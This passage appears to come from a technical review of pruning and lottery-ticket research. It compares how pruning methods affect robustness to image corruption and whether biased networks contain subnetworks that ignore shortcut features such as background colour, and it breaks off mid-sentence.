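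### Six pruning methods compared

In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) argued that such losses came from unsuitable pruning methods or from networks that were too small before pruning. They trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, using five VGG and ResNet architectures, five sparsities from 50% to 95%, and six pruning methods. They ran each combination five times, producing 750 pruned networks.

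Two of the methods, fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning, were traditional. Fine-tuning here meant pruning once and then training for 40 more passes through the data.

Weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding came from lottery-ticket research. Both removed 20% of the remaining weights per round and needed 13 rounds to reach about 95% sparsity.

The last two methods, edge-popup and biprop, never train the weights. Edge-popup gives each weight in a random network a score. At every training step, the network runs with only its highest-scoring weights, and the update changes only the scores. A dropped weight can return if its score rises. The final scores determine the mask. In the main experiments, all the starting weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign, so everything the network learned was in the mask. Biprop also learns a mask over random weights, but it starts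 with weights of many sizes and reduces the remaining weights to two values during training.

Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning made the networks less robust than their dense versions, particularly at high sparsity. The two rewinding methods moderately improved accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Edge-popup and biprop improved accuracy on corrupted images the most, but sometimes slightly reduced it on clean ones. At high sparsity, both worked better when the original network was larger. Edge-popup also improved robustness when the starting weights had many different sizes, so limiting weights to two values cannot explain the whole gain.

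The ranking depended on the architecture. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered images, averaged over three runs. "Global" pruning could remove a larger share of weights from some layers than from others, while "layerwise" pruning removed the same share from every layer.

| Method | Corrupted, 80% sparsity | Corrupted, 90% | Corrupted, 95% | Clean, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
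| None (dense network) | 73.7% | 73.7% | 73.7% | 95.1% |
| Weight rewinding | 74.4% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 95.1% |
| Learning-rate rewinding | 75.7% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 95.7% |
| Edge-popup, global | 74.4% | 76.0% | 73.4% | 92.7% |
| Edge-popup, layerwise | 76.7% | 75.6% | 73.1% | 94.0% |
| Biprop, global | 74.3% | 74.6% | 73.4% | 92.1% |
| Biprop, layerwise | 76.1% | 75.1% | 73.8% | 93.8% |

At 95% sparsity, edge-popup and biprop no longer had a real advantage over the dense network, and learning-rate rewinding did best. The rewinding methods used a slightly different version of ResNet-18 from the others. Diffenderfer and colleagues used the better-performing version for the dense network, so the table may understate the gains from rewinding.

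Changing the training images had a much larger effect than pruning. AugMix, a method that mixes randomly altered copies of each training image, raised the dense ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted images from 73.7% to 89.2%. Combining AugMix with learning-rate rewinding gave 89.8% at about 80% sparsity.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of pruning method cannot fully explain the disagreement. Liebenwein and colleagues repeated the whole learning-rate schedule after every round of pruning, which is essentially learning-rate rewinding. Diffenderfer and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier study used this type of method, and pointed out that pruning harmed smaller networks more in that study.

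Network size explains only some of the results. The wide ResNet's prune potential fell by just 2.3 points on corrupted images, as the size explanation predicts. But VGG-16's prune potential fell by 17 points, even though it could also lose 98% of its weights without harm on clean images.

The two studies also measured different things. One tested whether a pruned network stays within half a point of the dense one on each corruption, while the other averaged accuracy over all 15 corruptions. An average can rise while accuracy on one corruption falls, as happened with the ResNet-18 that combined AugMix with learning-rate rewinding at about 80% sparsity. Its average was 0.6 points above the dense network's, but on images with Gaussian noise it scored 78.5%, compared with 81.7% for the dense network, which would fail the half-point test.

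Training time also differed between the pruned and dense networks. The dense ResNet-18 trained for 160 passes, while the rewinding methods, which returned to pass 12 in each of 13 rounds, used 14 × 160 − 13 × 12 = 2,084 passes. Under learning-rate rewinding, the final weights had been trained for all 2,084. Jin and colleagues had found that extra training of this kind, without any pruning, could account for most of the gain in ordinary accuracy.

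Weight rewinding is a useful comparison because it resets the weights to pass 12 each time, so the final weights come from only 160 passes. The other passes are used to choose the mask. At 95% sparsity, weight rewinding beat the dense network by 0.6 points on corrupted images, and learning-rate rewinding beat it by 1.9. Longer training could explain the difference, but testing this would require training a dense network for 2,084 passes.

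Diffenderfer and colleagues added the components of learning-rate rewinding one at a time, at 95% sparsity. Pruning once and fine-tuning for longer gave 70.9% accuracy on corrupted images. Restarting the learning-rate schedule raised this to 72.6%, still below the dense network. Spreading the pruning over four or more rounds raised it to at least 75%. Each round also adds 148 training passes, so this experiment could not separate the effect of gradual pruning from that of longer training. But weight rewinding also needed several rounds to get its full benefit, even though its final weights received no extra training, so gradual pruning probably finds a better mask.

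### What random networks contain

Edge-popup searches for the subnetworks described by the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Unlike the original hypothesis, the strong version holds that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that is accurate without training.

Diffenderfer and colleagues used a proved version of this to support their argument. Take any trained network with *ℓ* layers of width *w* and bounded weights, and call it the target. A random network with two-valued weights, 2*ℓ* layers and a width of order

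*ℓw*^(3/2)/ε + *ℓw* log(*ℓw*/δ)

contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, a subnetwork whose output is within ε of the target's. For a target with five layers of width 100, an error of 0.1 and a probability of 99%, the expression comes to about 55,000 before constant factors. The random network in the theorem would thus be hundreds of times wider than the target, whereas the experiments found good subnetworks in networks of normal size.

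If the target is robust to corruption, the random network contains a robust subnetwork. By the same argument, it also contains a subnetwork that approximates a target trained to classify birds by their backgrounds. The theorem doesn't predict which one a search will find. Edge-popup searches for a mask with low training loss, and on biased data a mask that detects the background would have low loss.

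### Testing one frequency at a time

CIFAR-10-C covers a limited range of corruptions, so Diffenderfer and colleagues also tested the networks with a Fourier analysis. This treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves are broad changes in brightness or colour, such as the change from sky to sea, and high-frequency waves are fine detail such as grain. They added one wave at a time to the test images:

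*X*ᵢⱼ = *X* + *r*ε*U*ᵢⱼ.

Here *X* is the image, *U*ᵢⱼ is the wave with frequencies *i* and *j*, ε sets its strength, and *r* is +1 or −1 at random. They used strengths of 3, 4 and 6 and plotted the error for every wave as a heatmap.

On a small convolutional network at 80% sparsity, edge-popup and biprop reduced the error at nearly all frequencies, by up to 50 points. Rewinding gave mild to moderate improvements over much of the range. Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning increased the error at many frequencies, sometimes by 10 points. The gains on CIFAR-10-C were therefore not limited to the corruptions in that test set. But the waves do not change which objects and backgrounds appear together, so the heatmaps do not measure reliance on backgrounds.

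### Moving masks between domains and removing layers

A ticket's mask might also be tied to the data used to find it. Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019), in *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, tested this by classifying Amazon reviews of books, electronics, films, CDs and household goods as positive or negative. They pruned a small convolutional network on one product category in 20 rounds, removing 35% of the remaining weights each time. They then trained the network with each round's mask on a different category and compared it with a ticket found in that category.

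Masks from books and electronics lost 3 to 5% in accuracy at sparsities up to 90%. Masks from CDs did better than tickets found on the new category itself, even above 99% sparsity. Starting the masked network from its original weights rather than new random ones made little difference up to about 96% sparsity.

These results suggest that a mask isn't closely tied to the vocabulary of one domain. But every network was trained on labelled reviews from the new category, so it could learn new cues there. A deployed network that relies on a shortcut gets no such retraining. The experiment is closer to a test of whether a biased network's mask could be reused with better data than a test of whether the pruned network is robust.

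*When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization* (Jordao, de Araújo and colleagues, 2023) removed whole layers before training. It scored the layers using the random starting weights and their gradients, deleted the lowest-scoring blocks, and trained the rest on clean CIFAR-10 images. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the full network. CIFAR-10.2 is a second test set for the same ten classes.

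| Network | Blocks removed | CIFAR-10-C, points | CIFAR-10.2, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 1 | +1.13 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-32 | 3 | −0.05 | −1.15 |
| ResNet-32 | 4 | +1.61 | −0.65 |
| ResNet-56 | 3 | +0.59 | +0.70 |
| ResNet-56 | 4 | +3.73 | +1.75 |
| ResNet-56 | 5 | −0.16 | +0.70 |
| ResNet-56 | 12 | +1.98 | −1.95 |

The smaller network did worse than its full version in 5 of the 14 comparisons, and Jordao and colleagues found no pattern in the failures. Removing a fifth block from ResNet-56 turned a gain of 3.73 points into a loss of 0.16. Such a large change between neighbouring settings suggests that random variation between training runs accounts for many of the differences in the table.

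These masks come from an untrained network, so they cannot carry over a shortcut that a dense network learned in training. The smaller network could still learn the same shortcut from scratch if it is trained on biased data.

### Networks that are sparse throughout training

Dynamic sparse training also does not require first training a dense network to completion. The network starts sparse, and at regular intervals the algorithm removes some of the smallest weights and activates others elsewhere. SET chooses the new positions at random, while RigL chooses those where the loss has the steepest gradient.

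Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Dynamic Sparse Training Versus Dense Training* that dynamic sparse training makes networks more robust to corruption at low sparsity, from about 10% to 50%. In nine settings, they compared dense training with three dynamic sparse methods: RigL; MEST, which temporarily allows extra weights; and GraNet, which starts denser and regrows fewer weights than it deletes. The table gives accuracy on corrupted data for five of the settings.

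| Network and data | Sparsity | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10-C | 40% | 73.32% | 73.64% | 73.47% | 73.32% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100-C | 40% | 51.65% | 52.56% | 52.56% | 51.78% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 10% | 38.38% | 38.70% | 38.64% | 38.72% |
| DeiT (a vision transformer), ImageNet-C | 10% | 54.68% | 54.73% | 55.15% | 54.94% |
| I3D, video clips of human actions | 10% | 53.58% | 55.00% | 56.30% | 55.21% |

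Sparse training did better in every comparison except one, which was a tie. Most of the gains on images were below one point, while those on video were 1.4 to 2.7 points. The consistency of the gains is better evidence than any single gain. A network at 10% sparsity keeps 90% of its weights, so these results don't apply to the heavy pruning in the earlier experiments.

To look for a cause, Wu and colleagues removed either the high or the low frequencies from clean test images. Sparse and dense networks did about equally well without the low frequencies, but the sparse networks kept more of their accuracy without the high ones, so they seem to depend less on fine detail. This fits the sparse networks' larger gains on noisy images, because noise consists largely of high frequencies.

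Wu and colleagues attributed the gain to implicit regularisation, which comes from the training procedure itself. Liebenwein and colleagues used the same idea to explain the opposite result, suggesting that pruned networks are fragile because having fewer weights reduces this effect. As the earlier results on regularisation also suggest, appealing to implicit regularisation isn't enough to predict whether a sparse network will be more robust.

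### Robust to noise but reliant on the background

Wu and colleagues stated the condition that separates their tests from tests of shortcuts. The images change, but the relation between image and label stays the same:

*p*_train(*x*) ≠ *p*_test(*x*), while *p*_train(*y* | *x*) = *p*_test(*y* | *x*).

A blurred photograph of a ship still shows water around the ship, so if water was a useful cue for "ship" before the blur, it still is afterward. A shortcut test has to break that link, for example by showing ships on land.

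The invented figures below show how far the two tests can diverge. Both classifiers trained on data like Waterbirds.

| Classifier | Clean images, usual backgrounds | Blurred images, usual backgrounds | Clean images, balanced backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the background | 95% | 93% | 50% |
| Uses only the bird | 90% | 75% | 90% |

A corruption test compares the first two columns. The background classifier looks more robust on this test because blur obscures the outline of a beak long before it hides the difference between a lake and a forest.

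A sparse network that gives less weight to high frequencies might even rely more on a shortcut such as the background in a photo of a bird, because the background's colour is largely low-frequency information, while the bird's markings are often fine, high-frequency detail. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

Two other results from Wu and colleagues are more relevant to shortcuts. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, dense training scored 37.8% and the sparse methods scored 38.3% to 40.0%. Drawings often lack the usual photographic backgrounds, so a shortcut may fail there, but textures and shapes also change. Wu and colleagues also showed heatmaps for a few images. The sparse networks' heatmaps highlighted smaller regions, such as a cat's face instead of its face and body, but in a picture with a complicated background they also highlighted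 some of the surroundings. A few heatmaps cannot establish how much a prediction depends on the background.

In *REST*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2023) made the corruption itself a shortcut. In their version of corrupted CIFAR-10, most training images in a class had the same type of corruption, and exceptions made up 0.5% to 5% of the data. The test set removed this correlation, so a network had to ignore the type of corruption, not just tolerate it. They also used coloured digits, and face photographs in which gender was a shortcut for age.

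They trained sparse networks with RigL, with and without upweighting the exceptions, and reported each method's accuracy at its best sparsity, between 95% and 99.95%. Upweighting raised accuracy in all nine settings, by 2.0 to 13.6 points. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions, for example, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 26.7%. After sparse training alone, the networks therefore still relied on the shortcut a good deal, and changing the loss could reduce that reliance. Sagawa and colleagues had likewise found that small networks helped only when training upweighted the minority groups.

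It is unclear whether RigL alone improved on a dense network. The results table lists 25.9% for the dense network in the same setting, against RigL's 23.5%. But elsewhere the paper reports a gain of 9.9 points over ordinary dense training, which implies a dense accuracy of 16.8%. The 25.9% figure may come from a dense network that also had upweighting. If so, RigL alone did beat ordinary dense training.

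None of these six studies measured both robustness to corruption and reliance on a known shortcut in the same pruned networks. Researchers could do so by applying Diffenderfer and colleagues' six methods to a network trained on Waterbirds and measuring flip rates on clean and blurred images at each sparsity. Diffenderfer and colleagues' hypothesis about subnetworks that tolerate corruption is separate from the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, which is about subnetworks that ignore a shortcut.

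## Does a biased network contain a subnetwork that ignores the shortcut?

Even a network that relies heavily on a shortcut may contain a subnetwork that largely ignores it, as Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) argued in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* They claimed that deleting the right weights from a trained, biased network makes it much less biased, with no further training. They also claimed that a dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, if trained alone for the same number of steps, does better than the full network on data where the shortcut fails. This is the functional lottery ticket hypothesis. The original lottery ticket hypothesis only requires the subnetwork to match the full network on data like the training data.

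They motivated this with a linear model that has one core feature and many shortcuts, each worth +1 or −1. Suppose there are 100 shortcuts and each agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. A classifier with a weight of 0.1 on every shortcut gives the correct class an average score of 100 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 8. A classifier with a weight of 1 on the core feature has the same sum of squared weights but gives a score of only 1. Training favours high scores for a given size of weights, so it favours the shortcuts. A classifier limited to two non-zero weights can't combine enough shortcuts to get this advantage, so it has to use the core feature. This is like case (b) of the earlier invented example, in which the shortcut was spread over several small weights.

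### How modular probing works

To look for such subnetworks, Zhang and colleagues used modular probing, a method from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020). It has six steps:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a target task, such as naming a digit whatever its colour, and collect labelled examples of it.
3. Give each weight *w*ᵢ a trainable number *l*ᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping the weight to σ(*l*ᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*ᵢ)). Csordás and colleagues start every weight at a probability of 0.9, or *l*ᵢ ≈ 2.2.
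4. For each batch of examples, keep or drop every weight at random with these probabilities, and run the network with the dropped weights set to zero.
5. Compute the loss on the target task, add a penalty α∑*l*ᵢ, and update only the *l*ᵢ.
6. At the end, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5 and delete the rest.

The random choice in step 4 uses two random numbers between 0 and 1, *U*₁ and *U*₂, and a temperature τ:

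*s*ᵢ = σ((*l*ᵢ − log(log *U*₁ / log *U*₂)) / τ).

The weight stays if *s*ᵢ is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(*l*ᵢ). A jump from 0 to 1 has no useful slope for training, so the update uses the slope of *s*ᵢ instead. The mask entries must be exactly 0 or 1 because fractions would rescale the weights and could change what the network computes. The penalty lowers every *l*ᵢ at the same rate, so a weight survives only if training on the target task raises its *l*ᵢ enough to offset the penalty.

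Csordás and colleagues learned one mask for a CIFAR-10 classifier using all ten classes, then another using every class except aeroplanes. Without the weights needed only for aeroplanes, the network labelled aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

### A digit classifier inside a colour classifier

Zhang and colleagues tested their claims on FullColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten colours. In one of the two sources of training data, every digit had the colour assigned to its class. In the other, 90% did and the rest had random colours, which made up about 5% of all training digits if the two sources were equally large. An ordinarily trained network scored about 58% on test digits with random colours, so it relied heavily on colour.

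They then split the randomly coloured digits in half. They learned one mask for naming the digit and another for naming the colour on the first half, and tested the resulting subnetworks on the second. The digit subnetwork recognised randomly coloured digits clearly better than the full network it came from. In the first layer, the colour mask covered a wider range of weights than the digit mask, as in the linear example.

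To test the functional lottery ticket hypothesis, they reset the weights that survived the digit mask to their starting values and trained them on the biased data. This "oracle" subnetwork beat the full network by a wide margin on random colours and matched it on the biased data. Random masks with the same sparsity, either overall or in every layer, stayed below 60% accuracy, so being smaller was not enough. The advantage also disappeared when they used the oracle mask with new random starting weights.

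They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to the full network, because the oracle's mask came from data without the shortcut. A practical method would have to find the mask using the biased data.

### Modular Risk Minimization

Their practical method, Modular Risk Minimization, has three stages. The first trains the full network from its starting weights *w*₀ in the ordinary way. The second freezes the trained weights *w* and learns a mask on the same training data by minimising

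ordinary loss of (*m* ⊙ *w*) + α∑*l*ᵢ,

where *m* is the randomly sampled mask. The third keeps the weights with *l*ᵢ > 0, resets them to their values in *w*₀ and trains them for as many steps as the first stage took. No stage needs labels for the shortcut.

Besides the coloured digits, Zhang and colleagues used ten kinds of object, cut out of photographs and pasted onto plain colours (ColoredObject) or scenery (SceneObject). The table gives accuracy on test images with random colours or backgrounds. The last column shows how far the method closed the gap between the full network and a network trained without the shortcut.

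| Dataset | Full network | Modular Risk Minimization | Trained without the shortcut | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullColoredMNIST | 57.8% | 73.0% | 99.0% | 37% |
| ColoredObject | 43.7% | 54.9% | 72.4% | 39% |
| SceneObject | 37.3% | 39.4% | 56.5% | 11% |

The gain on SceneObject is smaller than the standard deviation across runs of the full network (2.7 points), but the gains on the other two datasets are far too large to be noise. The method also worked with other training losses. For example, accuracy on FullColoredMNIST rose from 78.3% to 85.5% with group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

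These gains can't come from longer training of the final weights, because the third stage starts again from *w*₀. But on ColoredObject, accuracy on the training sources also rose, from 87.6% to 94.0%. Ignoring the background shouldn't by itself improve accuracy on data where the background helps, so part of the gain on ColoredObject probably came from better object recognition in general.

*Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution* (Ashok, Devaguptapu and Balasubramanian, 2022) describes a later method that learns the mask and the weights together, with penalties that favour features used across several training sources. On coloured digits where the correlation between colour and label reversed at test time, the method raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 35.2% to 38.2%, so the network still depended mostly on colour.

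### When the shortcut is always right

Modular Risk Minimization depends on the exceptions in its training data. Suppose that a subnetwork can classify the digits by shape alone or by colour alone, and treat the penalty as a fixed price α for each of the *k* weights it keeps. The search prefers shape if

*L*_shape + α*k*_shape < *L*_colour + α*k*_colour,

where *L* is the loss on the training data. If a share *q* of the digits have the wrong colour, spread evenly over the nine other classes, the lowest average loss that a colour classifier can reach is

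−(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*) − *q* ln(*q*/9).

This is 0.28 for *q* = 4.5%, roughly the share in FullColoredMNIST, 0.01 for *q* = 0.1%, and zero for *q* = 0. At *q* = 0, colour and shape fit the data equally well, so the search keeps whichever needs fewer weights.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) tested this extreme case in *Agree to Disagree*. Their MM-Dominoes images have a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a 7 or 9 in the bottom half. In training, both halves always indicate the same class. The top digit acts as the shortcut because 0 and 1 are easier to tell apart than 7 and 9. When they randomised the top digit at test time, the subnetworks from Modular Risk Minimization did no better than chance. They concluded that the full network had learned to ignore the bottom half completely, so it contained no unbiased subnetwork.

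The mask search could have failed even if a suitable subnetwork existed, because it used the same perfectly correlated images and nothing in its loss favoured the bottom digit. This is plausible because Kirichenko and colleagues could still recover the core feature from a network trained on a perfect shortcut. A mask search on images with a random top digit would better test whether MM-Dominoes networks contain a usable subnetwork.

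A mask search can therefore find a subnetwork that ignores the shortcut only if the network has learned something about the core feature and the search data reward using it. Balanced data can meet the second condition but not the first. By Qiu and colleagues' formula, once a network has learned a shortcut that matches the label 99% of the time, the training signal for the core feature falls to about 4% of its normal strength. It falls to 0.4% if the match is 99.9% and to zero if the match is perfect. With a perfect shortcut, the network must have learned about the core feature in pre-training or before it came to rely on the shortcut.

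In *Debiasing surgeon*, Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for the first condition. They trained networks on 60,000 digits with coloured backgrounds, froze the weights, and learned masks on a separate set in which colour and digit were unrelated. They learned the masks by minimising the loss on the digits plus a penalty for the colour information that a small added classifier could extract. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images. The counts of conflicting images are calculated from the size of the training set.

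| Training images with the matching colour | Conflicting images | Full network | Subnetwork, single weights removed | Subnetwork, whole units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 600 | 88.5% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| 99.5% | 300 | 74.2% | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| 99.7% | 180 | 46.0% | 89.4% | 92.5% |
| 99.9% | 60 | 10.0% | 22.3% | 19.9% |

With 180 conflicting images in the training data, the full network got fewer than half of the test digits right, but the search still found a good digit classifier inside it. With 60, the search found almost nothing. Nahon and colleagues' explanation was that the full network was trained on too few conflicting images to learn shape separately from colour.

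A subnetwork can also ignore the shortcut and still be poor at the task. On digits with two background colours, the full network's accuracy ranged from 8% when both colours conflicted with the digit to 100% when both matched. The subnetwork scored between 35% and 40% in all four groups, so colour made little difference. But its average accuracy was only 36%, compared with 59% for the full network.

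Methods that search without balanced data also need examples that contradict the shortcut. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) argues from theory that finding the best unbiased subnetwork depends on balancing bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. De Moura Matos and colleagues' BISE method learns its mask on reweighted biased data, and they state that it can work only if the trained network contains an unbiased subnetwork.

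### Finding a subnetwork or building one

Finding a subnetwork that ignores the shortcut doesn't prove that the biased network was already using it to classify digits. Edge-popup finds accurate subnetworks even in random networks, and modular probing works in much the same way. Modular probing uses gradient descent on labelled examples, and its only restriction is that each weight must end up at zero or at its frozen value. For a network with a million weights, that leaves a million choices to fit to the data, so mask search is a form of training. If the data is balanced, the search may build a digit classifier from weights that didn't have that function in the full network.

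Suppose a trained model computes

1.0*s* + 0.3*c* − 0.3*c*,

where *s* is the shortcut, *c* is the core feature, and the last two terms come from two separate hidden units whose weights never moved far from their random starting values. The core feature cancels out, so the model ignores it completely. A mask that deletes the first and third terms leaves 0.3*c*, which is always right. Deleting the first and second terms instead leaves −0.3*c*, which is always wrong. Both subnetworks are "in" the model, and only the labels in the mask search determine which one comes out.

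A mask can also carry information from the training that produced it into later training. *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking* (2023) studied networks that first memorise their training data and only much later do well on test data. When a network was trained again with a mask taken after test accuracy had improved, its test accuracy rose almost together with its training accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' oracle mask could similarly have passed on information from the randomly coloured digits, even though the final weights were never trained on those digits. The oracle's failure with new starting weights fits this explanation, since a mask can only select useful weights if it was chosen using their values. Measuring the masked network's accuracy at its starting weights, before any retraining, would be a quick check.

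Modular Risk Minimization is less open to this objection because its search uses only biased data. But its gains don't show that the trained network already contained a less biased subnetwork, because the search adds a second round of learning from the examples that don't fit the shortcut.

The data used for the search can make a large difference. On corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% exceptions, Nahon and colleagues searched a pre-trained ResNet-18 using balanced data. Removing whole units raised its accuracy from 20.5% to 52.0%, and removing single weights gave 51.6% while deleting only 7% of them. De Moura Matos and colleagues used the same kind of dataset and network but searched with biased data, and their subnetwork reached 21.9%, no better than their full network. Balanced data could have helped the search recognise features the network already had, or helped it build new ones.

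Running the same mask search on an untrained network of the same shape, with the same examples and number of updates, would show whether the search finds an existing subnetwork or builds a new one. If the search reached 95% accuracy in the biased network and 94% in the untrained one, the biased network's training would have contributed almost nothing. If it reached only 40% in the untrained network, most of the useful structure would have come from training. A network trained on an unrelated task would be a second comparison, since any training might make weights easier to select from.

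Zhang, Nahon, De Moura Matos and colleagues compared their subnetworks with full networks, random masks or other debiasing methods, but none of their main experiments includes a mask search in an untrained network. In the nearest substitute, Nahon and colleagues trained networks on digits with 99% matching colours and stopped training early. Within the first pass through the data, the networks had fitted the colours perfectly, and the researchers found that the networks had learned nothing separate about the digits. After ten passes, the full network scored 16.7% on unbiased images and the subnetwork 46.4%, with large differences between runs. If mask search could build a digit classifier from almost any weights, it should have done well much earlier.

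That suggests the search finds an existing subnetwork rather than building one. So does its failure at 99.9% matching colours, where it had 36,000 balanced training images to learn from. But the penalty on colour information may have held the search back in both cases. When Nahon and colleagues made the penalty 20 times as strong on a well-trained network, the subnetwork's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 23.3%. The normal penalty could do similar damage in a network whose features nearly all carry colour. Repeating the search without the penalty would show whether it was responsible.

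Researchers have used the random-network control to study other questions. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) included it in *Break It Down*, a study of whether networks solve a combined task by splitting it into parts. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) used it on language models. In a pre-trained model, mask search detected grammatical information better than a small added network did. In a random model, mask search scored much lower than the added network on sentence structure and name recognition, so it was less able to learn these tasks by itself. Recognising digits is much easier than parsing sentences, though, so a mask over random weights may be enough for it.

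Another test, which needs no random network, is to delete the subnetwork and measure what the remaining weights can do. Csordás and colleagues trained a network to do two separate additions and learned a mask for the first. When they removed the weights in that mask, accuracy fell from 100% to 20% on the first addition but only to 94% on the second, so the full network had been using those weights mainly for the first. In a biased digit classifier, removing the digit subnetwork should likewise destroy any accuracy the network has on randomly coloured digits but leave its responses to colour largely intact. Removing the same number of weights from each layer at random would show how much of the damage comes from deletion alone. The test works only if shape and colour depend on largely different weights.

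## Can pruning be aimed at a shortcut?

Targeted pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute to a shortcut, rather than the smallest weights. Searching for a pruning mask on balanced data can do this, but anyone with balanced data could instead use DFR to retrain only the last layer. Targeted pruning would be more useful if it worked with just the biased training data.

Three methods try to aim pruning at a shortcut. Park, Lee and colleagues proposed debiased contrastive weight pruning (DCWP) in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*. Le and colleagues followed with PruSC in 2024, and De Moura Matos and colleagues with BISE in 2026. Each method freezes an ordinarily trained network and learns a mask on training data in which the bias-conflicting examples count for more. DCWP and PruSC then fine-tune the remaining weights, a step that is optional in BISE.

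| Method | Parts removed | How it finds bias-conflicting examples | Shortcut labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCWP | Single weights | Mistakes of a deliberately biased second network | Not needed |
| PruSC | Single weights | Clusters in the network's activations | Not needed |
| BISE | Neurons or filters | Labels for the shortcut | Needed, or guessed by a second network |

### Why a mask learned on biased data keeps the shortcut

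Park and colleagues analysed a linear model much like the one Zhang and colleagues used to motivate the functional lottery ticket hypothesis. The label is +1 or −1. One core feature always equals the label, and each of many shortcuts equals it with probability *p*. The model is already trained, and αᵢ is its weight on shortcut *i* divided by its weight on the core feature. A mask search chooses the probability π_core of keeping the core weight and the probability πᵢ of keeping each shortcut weight. They proved that the error on the training data is at most

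2 exp(−2(π_core + (2*p* − 1) ∑αᵢπᵢ)² / (4∑αᵢ² + 1)).

On test data in which the shortcuts are random, *p* is one half, so the shortcut term disappears and the limit becomes

2 exp(−2π_core² / (4∑αᵢ² + 1)).

Keeping a shortcut weight lowers the first limit and has no effect on the second. For example, if *p* is 0.95, each shortcut the mask keeps adds 0.9αᵢ to the average training score for the correct label but adds nothing on the test data. A search on biased data therefore favors keeping both the core feature and the shortcuts, and the sparsity penalty removes only shortcuts that contribute too little.

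The theory's remedy is to add examples in which every shortcut points to the wrong label. If these make up a share φ of the data, the factor 2*p* − 1 becomes 2*p*(1 − φ) − 1, which is zero when φ = 1 − 1/(2*p*). For *p* = 0.95, about 47% of the data must be counterexamples. The shortcuts then agree with the label exactly half the time, so keeping them no longer lowers the limit on training error.

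The limits are loose, however. A mask that keeps only the core weight never makes a mistake in this model, but the limit on its test error can't fall below 2e⁻², or 27%. The test limit is the same whether the mask keeps the shortcuts or deletes them. The theorems therefore explain why a search on biased data gains little by deleting a shortcut, but they don't show how much deleting it would reduce test error.

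### Finding the exceptions

To find bias-conflicting examples without bias labels, DCWP trains a second network to be as biased as possible. Its loss is (1 − *u*^*q*)/*q*, where *u* is the probability the network gives to the correct class and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *u*^*q*. With *q* = 0.5, this multiplier is three times as large at *u* = 0.9 as at *u* = 0.1. Training therefore gives more weight to examples the network already classifies correctly with high confidence, which are mostly bias-aligned. DCWP then treats the training examples this network misclassifies as bias-conflicting.

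On corrupted CIFAR-10, where the type of image corruption is the shortcut and 1% of the training images are exceptions, this procedure found 75% of the exceptions. Of the images it collected, 86% were exceptions. When Park and colleagues instead collected images with an ordinary network stopped early, only 20% of those were exceptions, and DCWP's final accuracy on unbiased images fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, still above the dense network's 28.0%.

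This approach relies on the network's mistakes, so if a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, the approach needs an earlier saved version of it. PruSC instead takes the trained network's activations in the last hidden layer for every training image and sorts them into eight clusters with *k*-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. If at least 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, PruSC treats the cluster's other images as likely exceptions, such as a blond man among dark-haired men. It then builds a subset of about 10% of the training data, with equal numbers from each class. The subset includes all the likely exceptions, and PruSC draws the rest evenly from the clusters.

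The method assumes that images with the same shortcut lie close together. In support, Le and colleagues report that 97.3% of the CelebA training images matched the most common gender in their cluster. But their appendix lists 53,483 dark-haired men and 18,417 blond women in the training set, with only 1,558 dark-haired women and 1,102 blond men. Sorting the images by hair colour alone would give a match of 96.4%, so the 97.3% figure is weak evidence that the clusters follow gender.

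The same counts show that hair colour and gender were much more closely linked than in standard CelebA, where about half of the test images show dark-haired women. This experiment's accuracy figures are therefore not directly comparable with those from other papers.

BISE uses labels for the shortcut and weights the images so that every combination of class and shortcut has the same total weight. BiasedMNIST shows digits on coloured backgrounds. When 99% of its images have the colour that matches their digit, an image with a non-matching colour gets a weight of 90 and one with the matching colour gets about 0.1, so each non-matching image counts as much as 891 matching ones.

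When shortcut labels are unavailable, BISE can substitute the predictions of a second network trained for a single pass over the training data, because networks tend to learn the shortcut first. On CelebA, using these predictions raised accuracy on an unbiased test set from 76.5% to 87.5%, compared with 89.7% using the true labels. On BiasedMNIST, accuracy reached 95.8% with the predictions and 96.1% with the true labels.

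### What the masks learn from

DCWP learns its mask by minimising a classification loss that upweights the exceptions, plus a sparsity penalty and a contrastive loss. A contrastive loss pulls the activations of some pairs of examples together and pushes others apart. Let *z*ᵢ be the activations for example *i*, scaled to length 1. For another example *j* of the same class, the loss is

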